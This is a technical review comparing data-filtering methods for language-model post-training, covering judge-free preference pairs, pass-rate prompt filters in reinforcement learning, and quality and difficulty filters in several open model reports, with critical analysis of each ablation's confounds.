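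Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. An input x is a list of random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. A model is a direction θ, and its answer is 1 if θ·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The student gives answer 1 a probability of σ(θ·x). Raising the log-probability of an answer y moves the student by an amount proportional to (y − σ(θ·x))x. The preference loss does this for the chosen answer and the reverse for the rejected one, so each pair moves the student by

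(y_c − σ(θ·x))x − (y_r − σ(θ·x))x = (y_c − y_r)x.

The student's own prediction cancels out, and a pair has no effect when both teachers give the same answer. Averaged over many inputs, the step is proportional to u_c − u_r, where u_c and u_r are the two teachers' directions scaled to length 1.

Let α be the cosine between a model's direction and the correct one, so that α = 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. The step's component in the correct direction is α_c − α_r. If a student has α₀ = 0.8 and its teachers have α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3, both teachers are much worse than the student, but the step still has a component of +0.2 in the correct direction.

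The rest of the step points sideways and can do harm. Training helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ s,

where s measures how far the sideways part reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions, unrelated errors barely overlap, so s is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. The student improves with high probability provided that training stops in time, because it eventually picks up the teachers' errors too.

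The assumption of unrelated errors fits language models less well, since they learn from similar text and can share misconceptions. If both teachers make the same mistake, it cancels out of the step. Flaws that only the larger model has cause the trouble, and wordiness is a likely example.

### Does the judge add anything?

For the main test, Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, kept the Tülu 3 prompts, and replaced only the pairs. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

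| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 pairs, chosen by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The best of the judge-free sets performed about as well as the original pairs. Its 0.4-point lead means little, since it was the best of three sets on the benchmarks used for the comparison. The match is still striking, because GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B. GPT-4o's ratings cost around $10,000, and generating the answers with small models took about 6% of the original computation.

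The two sets of pairs differ in their answers as well as in who labelled them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. In a run that does, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs with Tülu 3's rating method, so only the choice of winner could change. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule, with similar results on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2.

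This is one of the cleanest tests of a scorer in this literature, and the scorer made no measurable difference to the average. But it covers only one use of the judge. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, GPT-4o also picked the best of four answers from different models, and a rule based on model size would be much less reliable when those models are of similar strength.

The result also held for OLMo 2. The judge-free pairs raised the 7B SFT model's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own judge-labelled pairs.

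### How large a gap, and how good a chosen answer?

Geng and colleagues then built a preference set from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a model on each set. They measured the quality gap in each set using GPT-4o's ratings of 10,000 answers per model on the 1-to-5 scale.

The average score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 pairs fell on the same curve, with a gap above 0.55. The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly up to the level of the model in training. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, which was much weaker than the Tülu 3 SFT model, gave smaller gains than expected from their gap, but replacing the 3B model's answers with the 72B model's added little. By contrast, SFT on the same chosen answers helped only when they came from a stronger model, and SFT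 on the 72B model's answers gave smaller gains than DPO with the 3B model's. The Tülu 3 model had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so more SFT may have had less to add.

When filtering pairs for plain DPO, the evidence here favours checking the gap between the two answers' scores before the chosen answer's absolute score. NVIDIA dropped Nemotron-4 pairs whose chosen answer was mediocre, but its loss also included an SFT term, which makes the chosen answer's quality matter more.

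Training the Tülu 3 model on pairs with a positive quality gap, where the chosen answer came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model, made it worse than it had been after SFT. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are far better than anything the model writes, making the rejected one less likely also suppresses good behaviour. They leave open which properties of a gap, besides its size, make it useful.

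### Olmo 3's pairs for reasoning

For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, both of which reason at length. They avoided the judge pipeline because it needs a varied pool of models, and few open models published their reasoning. They filtered only the chosen answers, by topic and model identity, since a bad rejected answer can make the contrast more useful.

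They tested the pairs against SFT on the chosen answers alone, starting from a development version of the 7B model:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (writes chosen answers) | 83.2 | 89.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (writes rejected answers) | 35.1 | 34.4 | 15.2 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 67.0 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
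| + more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| + DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered scores on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised scores on seven, with the largest gains in maths and code. It lowered them slightly on MMLU and the reasoning benchmark BigBenchHard, and by 4.5 points on IFEval.

The SFT result is odd because Qwen 3 32B beat the Olmo model by 13 points on average, and SFT on a stronger model's answers helped in Geng's experiments. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen in SFT. The learning rate may also have been too high for a second round of SFT, among other possible causes, and one run can't distinguish between them. The table is therefore better evidence for choosing DPO for this data than for any particular explanation.

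A second experiment tested whether the gain survived reinforcement learning. It used the released 7B SFT model and 1,000 steps of RLVR.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 |

The model trained with DPO scored 2.6 points higher than the one without it before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points higher afterwards. These scores come from single runs, but the pattern is consistent. On problems the team targeted directly, such as the maths set OMEGA, the two models ended up level. On AlpacaEval, the DPO model kept its early lead. It also solved more AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

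### Putting the judge back for direct answers

For the Instruct model, the team built pairs with and without a judge and tried combining them. It first updated the OLMo 2 judge pipeline with newer answering models and GPT-4.1 as the new judge. Then it changed how the pipeline picked the rejected answer.

| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
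| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and answering models | 55.4 |
| + always include answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| + reject the lowest-rated answer instead of a random one | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 |

New pairs built with a better judge and better answers scored no higher than the old ones. Ettinger and colleagues think the new answering models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Widening the gap between those answers recovered about two points, without further improvement in the judge. This agrees with Geng's results. Each step has its own score, which most filters in these reports lack.

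Most of the combined set's lead comes from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, where it scored 66.9, against 49.5 for the judge-free pairs and 53.6 for the best judged ones. Without that benchmark, the averages are 59.5 for the combined set, 58.6 for the judge-free pairs and 57.9 for the judged ones. The remaining lead of about one point may still be real, but the two sources complement each other less than the overall averages suggest.

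Both kinds of pair favoured long answers. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the judge-free pairs. The team therefore kept only the chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. It tried several cutoffs and compared the resulting models.

Right after DPO, the filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one on maths benchmarks such as MATH and AIME, which reward long answers. After reinforcement learning, it scored higher. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it may write during reinforcement learning, but they give no scores for the two final models. Because the result reversed, an ablation that stops at the stage where a filter is applied can mislead.

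The choice of prompts also mattered, in ways that were hard to predict. Adding code prompts to the preference data lowered code scores. AlpacaEval and logic puzzle scores improved with more pairs only up to 75,000–100,000, then fell or stalled, while AIME scores kept improving. The team started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, which it calls a strong baseline. It compared nine hand-made mixes with this sample, and its final mix did better than the sample.

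### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

The team also scored prompts by difficulty, with a different rule for nearly every model.

| Prompts | Model that answered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | The checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts | Drop if more than 62.5% of 8 answers are correct |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | The 7B model | Reuse the 7B selection |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | None | No pass-rate filter |
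| Maths for RL-Zero | The finished base model | Drop if all 8 answers are correct |

RL-Zero is an experimental version that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

With eight answers, more than 62.5% means at least six correct, so this is the same rule NVIDIA used for LN-Ultra and is just as noisy. The team did avoid one problem NVIDIA had by sampling from the model it was about to train, with the same sampling settings as in training.

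The filter has no lower limit, so prompts that the model never solved stayed in the data. After seeing the pass rates, the team manually halved the number of prompts from eight kinds of OMEGA problem on which the model did especially badly.

To filter chat prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, the team had a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on reasoning data write eight answers to each prompt. They compared every answer with a reference using the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The team dropped prompts with an average F1 below 0.1, as noisy or too hard, and those above 0.8. A low F1 can also just mean that the answer is long. If the reference is the single word "Paris" and the model writes a correct 20-word sentence, the F1 is 2 × 0.05 × 1 / 1.05, or about 0.095, and a prompt whose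 answers average that score would be dropped.

For most of the code prompts, the team also had to create the tests. A model rewrote each problem, solved it and wrote test cases. If the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, the team kept the problem and deleted the tests it failed. This removes broken tests, but if the solution has a bug that one test in ten exposes, the filter deletes that test and keeps the problem, so later answers with the same bug would earn a full reward.

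### What the team compared, and why it stopped filtering

Ettinger and colleagues don't report a run without the pass-rate filter or with a different cutoff, so they don't show that filtering beats not filtering. They trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning twice, once on prompts filtered with its own pass rates and once on prompts filtered with those of the stronger DPO model, and got similar results. This suggests that the SFT model had little left to learn from the extra prompts the DPO model could solve, and that pass rates from a closely related model are good enough for filtering.

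The filter also took a lot of compute. Sampling eight answers for each of the 104,869 prompts in the final Think dataset would produce about 839,000 answers, not counting answers for the prompts the filter removed. The 7B training run had 1,400 steps with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or about 717,000 answers, not counting any the team discarded. Measuring difficulty for the whole pool would therefore take about as much sampling as the training run. Sampling was the bottleneck throughout, and the 7B run used about 14 times as much compute to generate answers as to update the model.

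That helps explain why the team didn't repeat the measurement for the 32B model, a decision it attributes to limits on compute and time. Some of the reused prompts were probably too easy for the 32B model, which after DPO scored 74.5 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 60.6 and 75.1 for the 7B model.

The 32B run relied on active sampling instead. If a prompt's eight answers all get the same reward, the team discards them, as Meta did for Behemoth, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. This filters prompts by their difficulty for the current model, using scores that training already produces. The drawback is that the team spends compute generating answers that it then discards.

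The team tested active sampling on RL-Zero's maths prompts. It kept every batch full of usable answers, whereas without it the share of usable answers varied between batches and the loss was much noisier. The plots support the claim that training was steadier, but they don't include benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the final model was better.

A smaller change to the algorithm also affected how much each prompt counted. A common version of this kind of reinforcement learning divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, which gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved. If one answer in eight is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. If four in eight are correct, the advantage of each correct answer rises only from 0.5 to 1. The team left out the division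 for this reason, so such prompts count less than they otherwise would, but none are deleted.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a later release, used the same prompts but trained for 2,300 steps instead of 750, which is nearly three passes through the data. Its score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, but fell by 5 points on AlpacaEval. Performance hadn't levelled off when the team ran out of compute. Prompts chosen with the 7B model's pass rates were evidently still useful to a 32B model after several passes, so a precise difficulty filter looks less important than longer training.

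## Other open reports that trained with and without the filter

Meta reports no Llama 3 run without its general quality filter, and NVIDIA and the Allen Institute report no runs without their pass-rate filters. Some smaller open developers have trained models with and without similar filters, at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### A strict quality filter and a looser one

*ZGCM-1* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhongguancun Academy, a Chinese research institute, trained from scratch. Its SFT filter resembles the model-judge pruning in Llama 3. A scoring model, calibrated against human annotations, graded examples on criteria such as educational value, logical soundness and factual consistency, and fixed rules then sorted the examples into quality tiers.

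The team fine-tuned the same base checkpoint on three versions of one pool. The first had passed only basic format and structure checks. The second left out the examples marked for review or deletion, and the third kept only those that passed the strictest checks.

| Version | Examples | IFEval | MATH-500 | BigBenchHard | MMLU | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 2.08M | 72.6 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 55.0 | 67.78 |
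| Broader filter | 1.83M | 71.2 | 77.6 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 67.98 |
| Strictest filter | 1.15M | 71.9 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.9 | 68.83 |

The strictest filter removed 45% of the examples and raised the mean by about one point. The team concludes that quality matters more than volume, but BigBenchHard accounts for the whole gain. Without that benchmark, the unfiltered version has the highest mean at 69.6, compared with 68.6 for the broader filter and 68.9 for the strictest.

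The team reports one score per version and no spread across seeds. Three identical 7B runs for OLMo 2 had averages within 0.4 points, so the broader filter's 0.2-point lead over no filter is weak evidence that it helps. The strictest filter's lead could be real, although its smaller pool is a confound.

The control's scores on five of the six benchmarks are identical, to two decimals, to those of a model that the team describes elsewhere as trained on direct answers, before it added reasoning traces to the data. If this is the same model, the three versions may differ in their mix of reasoning and direct answers as well as in data quality. Adding reasoning traces raised that model's BigBenchHard score by 11 points and lowered its HumanEval+ score by 7 and its MMLU score by 3. The strictest filter changed the same three scores by +10, −6 and −1.

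The comparison between the two filters avoids this problem. The strict filter scored 0.85 points higher with 37.5% fewer examples, doing better on four benchmarks and worse on two. This is mild evidence against lenient rules such as Llama 3's, which kept an example if either of two scorers approved it. The result may not apply to Llama 3, though, because Meta had already removed many of the worst answers by rejection sampling before filtering.

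For the reasoning part of the final SFT mix, the team kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidates. The candidates were probably the SFT set for Olmo 3's 7B Think model, which has 290 more examples. If so, Zhongguancun Academy rejected 42% of the data that the Allen Institute had kept after its own eight filters. No run tests the effect of that rejection separately.

### Removing wrong direct answers

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE published a larger set of comparisons in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026). It fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B-Base into two models, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first.

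For the direct-answer model, ZTE checked 100,000 selected examples and found 7,106 with answers that failed. It used test cases for code, rule-based checkers for instruction following, and a language model with supporting tools for maths. Removing these examples raised the model's scores on AIME 2025 from 22.1 to 29.2, AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 32.5, IFEval from 81.2 to 83.4 and LiveCodeBench from 25.8 to 27.0. Its MATH-500 score fell from 86.7 to 86.1.

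This fits the Olmo team's claim that removing wrong answers helps models that answer directly. The filter changed the data size by only 7%, so size is a much smaller confound here than in the Zhongguancun test. But each AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 7 points is about two more problems solved. ZTE averaged 16 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training. ZTE calls correctness the "first-order filter", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of runs.

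ZTE deduplicated and filtered the data for the second stage of SFT for the reasoning model down to about 430,000 examples. It trained on these for five epochs (passes through the data), but on the larger original set for only one. With the filtered data, five of six scores rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points, while GPQA-Diamond fell by 4.0. The extra epochs could explain the gains, so the test can't show whether filtering hurts the reasoning model, as the Olmo claim would predict.

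### Dropping problems that are always solved

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA dropped every customer-service scenario that was solved in all 16 attempts or in none, but did not report a run that kept the easy ones. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for software repair.

In a study by Song and colleagues, two strong open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each software issue 3 to 12 times, and unit tests checked the repairs. The researchers dropped the issues that every attempt solved or every attempt failed to solve, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on successful attempts at the rest. They trained a control model on a random sample of all successful attempts. On the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on filtered data solved 57.8% and the control solved 54.2%.

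As with NVIDIA's scenarios, dropping the never-solved issues changes nothing, so the experiment tests only the effect of removing issues that were always solved. The paper credits the gain to verified, high-quality attempts, but both sets contained only verified attempts.

The number of attempts varied, so the filter was stricter on some issues than on others. An issue that the two models solve 80% of the time has a 51% chance of looking "always solved" after 3 attempts but only a 7% chance after 12. The pass rates also come from the two stronger models. The Qwen model solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training, so it could still have learned from many issues that were easy for the stronger models.

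Filtering also changed where the training data came from.

| Source | Type of issue | Successful attempts | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real | 5,685 | 2,948 |
| SWE-rebench | Real | 10,861 | 7,157 |
| R2E-Gym | Synthetic | 18,398 | 2,462 |
| SWE-smith | Synthetic | 17,901 | None listed |

The share of attempts at real issues rose from 31% to 80%. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues, so the model may have gained from more realistic training data instead of harder data. Drawing the control sample in the same proportions from each source would have separated the two effects.

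Song and colleagues don't say whether the two training sets were the same size. They mention training on about 60,000 instances, which is more than the 52,845 successful attempts in the table and far more than the 12,567 left after filtering. If both sets had close to 60,000 instances, a modest difference in size would matter little, because the resolve rate in a separate experiment was levelling off beyond 48,000.

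The gain of 3.6 points is 18 issues. If the two models disagreed on 100 issues, the filtered model would have solved 59 of them and the control 41. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, before counting any variation between training runs.

The result somewhat supports NVIDIA's similar rule for long agent conversations. It is less informative about pass-rate filters for reinforcement learning, which mostly drop prompts that would have had little effect on training.

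### Keeping the harder half

Meta removed about half of its SFT data as too easy for Llama 4 Maverick but did not report a score for training on the full set. ZTE used 150,000 maths problems with long reasoning and trained on both the full set and the harder half. It graded difficulty by how often the base model succeeded in four attempts and by the lengths of the question and answer. Every run lasted three epochs.

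| Training data | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,000 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 90.6 | 10.5 |
| 75,000 hard | 43.1 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 89.2 | 12.9 |
| 75,000 medium | 40.4 | 42.1 | 29.2 | 87.2 | 13.5 |
| 75,000 easy | 39.6 | 36.3 | 31.3 | 90.0 | 11.4 |
| 75,000 longest | 46.6 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 91.4 | 18.3 |

Training on the hard examples gave better results than training on the easy ones, especially on AIME 2024. The real gap could be larger, because three sets of 75,000 drawn from 150,000 examples must overlap. But training on only the hard examples gave worse results than training on all the data. Meta reports the opposite for Llama 4.

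The two results may be compatible, because Meta was concerned with how SFT affects later reinforcement learning, while ZTE tested these models right after SFT. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the models trained on half the data also got about half as many updates. Neither Meta nor ZTE has a comparison with a random half of the data.

Training on the longest solutions gave the best average, but the advantage over the full set came from IFEval and LiveCodeBench, which test skills that maths data doesn't directly teach. The two models scored about the same on the three maths benchmarks. In a separate experiment, ZTE found that a model trained only on maths often formatted its code so badly that the evaluator couldn't extract it, so part of the difference on LiveCodeBench may reflect formatting. The model trained on the 50,000 longest solutions scored 10.8 on LiveCodeBench, which suggests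 that the score varies a lot between runs.

### Four scores for choosing within a subject

ZTE also tested four scores for picking direct-answer examples within a subject. It calculated all of them with an existing Qwen3 8B chat model:

- **Length** is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer.
- **Loss** is how improbable the model finds the answer.
- **Entropy** is how uncertain the model is about each next token.
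- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD)** is the ratio of the loss with the prompt to the loss without it, so it is high when the prompt helps little.

ZTE combined the four scores in a weighted ranking to pick 100,000 maths examples, then trained again, leaving out one score each time. The last column is the average over the five benchmarks shown plus MATH-500.

| Scores used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench | Mean of six |
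|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 42.5 | 29.2 | 76.5 | 26.3 | 20.4 | 47.5 |
| Without length | 37.5 | 26.3 | 76.3 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 45.6 |
| Without loss | 38.8 | 26.7 | 76.2 | 25.6 | 22.8 | 46.8 |
| Without IFD | 42.1 | 28.8 | 74.5 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Without entropy | 41.7 | 29.2 | 76.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 47.7 |

Length contributed most. Leaving out loss lowered AIME scores by a few points, leaving out IFD lowered IFEval and ZebraLogic scores, and leaving out entropy made almost no difference. ZTE had set the weights based on gains on its benchmarks, so the full ranking had a built-in advantage in this comparison.

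ZTE also tried computing IFD as the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio. The difference favoured short answers, and selecting data by it raised the AIME 2025 score by 2.5 points over the baseline, compared with 12.1 for the ratio.

Whether high or low IFD scores worked better depended on the subject. Choosing the 100,000 code examples with the highest IFD lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 6.0 points relative to the baseline, while choosing those with the lowest raised it by 0.9. For maths, high IFD did better than low, but only by 2.1 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem. If the pattern holds for other models, using one cutoff for every subject, such as the threshold NVIDIA describes for its Nemotron-4 dialogues, would help some subjects and harm others. ZTE suspects the conflict comes from its model's small size.

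These experiments don't show that any of the scores beats random selection, because ZTE compared its models with Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, rather than with a model trained on randomly chosen examples. On AIME 2024, training on the highest-entropy maths examples beat that baseline by 5.8 points, and training on the lowest-entropy ones beat it by 2.5. Much of the gain probably came from training on ZTE's maths data, regardless of how the examples were chosen.

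### A difficulty classifier without a test

Upstage, a Korean company, built a more elaborate difficulty scorer for its 102-billion-parameter model. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), it collected about 140,000 query-response tuples in maths, code, science and medicine from five model configurations, such as GLM-4.5-Air with and without step-by-step reasoning. Upstage assumed that strong models give different answers to hard questions and the same answer to easy ones. A language model then labelled which of two questions was harder, and Upstage trained a classifier on these labels.

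The classifier needs no reference answer, and once trained it should take far less compute than sampling answers to every prompt. But agreement between models is an imperfect sign of difficulty. Five models can make the same mistake on a hard prompt, and they will give different answers to an easy one, such as a request to suggest a name for a cat.

Upstage used the classifier to filter and balance its SFT prompts and to choose about 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. It also repeatedly retrained a question-writing model to produce questions the classifier rated harder, which could teach that model to write questions that only look difficult. In its account of SFT and reinforcement learning, Upstage reports neither the classifier's accuracy nor a comparison with a model trained without it. The report therefore describes another way to rate difficulty, besides those in Llama 3 and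 Llama 4, but gives no evidence about whether such ratings work.

### Filtering by pass rate in reinforcement learning

ZTE's last relevant experiment tests the step left untested in the LN-Ultra, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3 reports. ZTE measured each prompt's pass rate by sampling five answers for maths and instruction-following prompts and two for code prompts. It then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts chosen in different ways.

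| Prompts used | Average of 11 benchmarks | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass rates | 59.9 | 76.9 | 31.9 | 23.7 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 60.2 | 79.9 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| 50% or more, below 100% | 59.4 | 80.2 | 29.3 | 19.2 |
| Above 0% and below 50% | 60.7 | 78.4 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Easy prompts first, then hard | 60.4 | 78.6 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

Dropping the prompts that were always or never solved raised the average by 0.35 points, and keeping only the harder ones raised it by 0.85. This comparison is cleaner than most because the number of prompts was fixed. The results are consistent with NVIDIA's and the Allen Institute's decision to drop easy prompts. However, ZTE reports no repeated runs, and five averages within 1.3 points of each other could easily change order with new seeds.

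All five averages are also below 61.0, the score of the SFT model from which ZTE started its main reinforcement learning run. If the experiments started from the same model, every version of the data lowered its average score, mostly because its ZebraLogic score fell from 61.5 to between 51 and 53. ZTE's main run used 53,000 prompts with pass rates strictly between 0% and 100% and reached 61.9, but there is no matching run without the filter.

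The hard-only result has another problem. Each code prompt has two answers, each either right or wrong, so its pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, never strictly between 0% and 50%. Yet ZTE describes the prompts for these experiments as 30% code, and the hard-only model had the highest LiveCodeBench score of the five. *NebulaExp-8B* doesn't explain which code prompts that run used.
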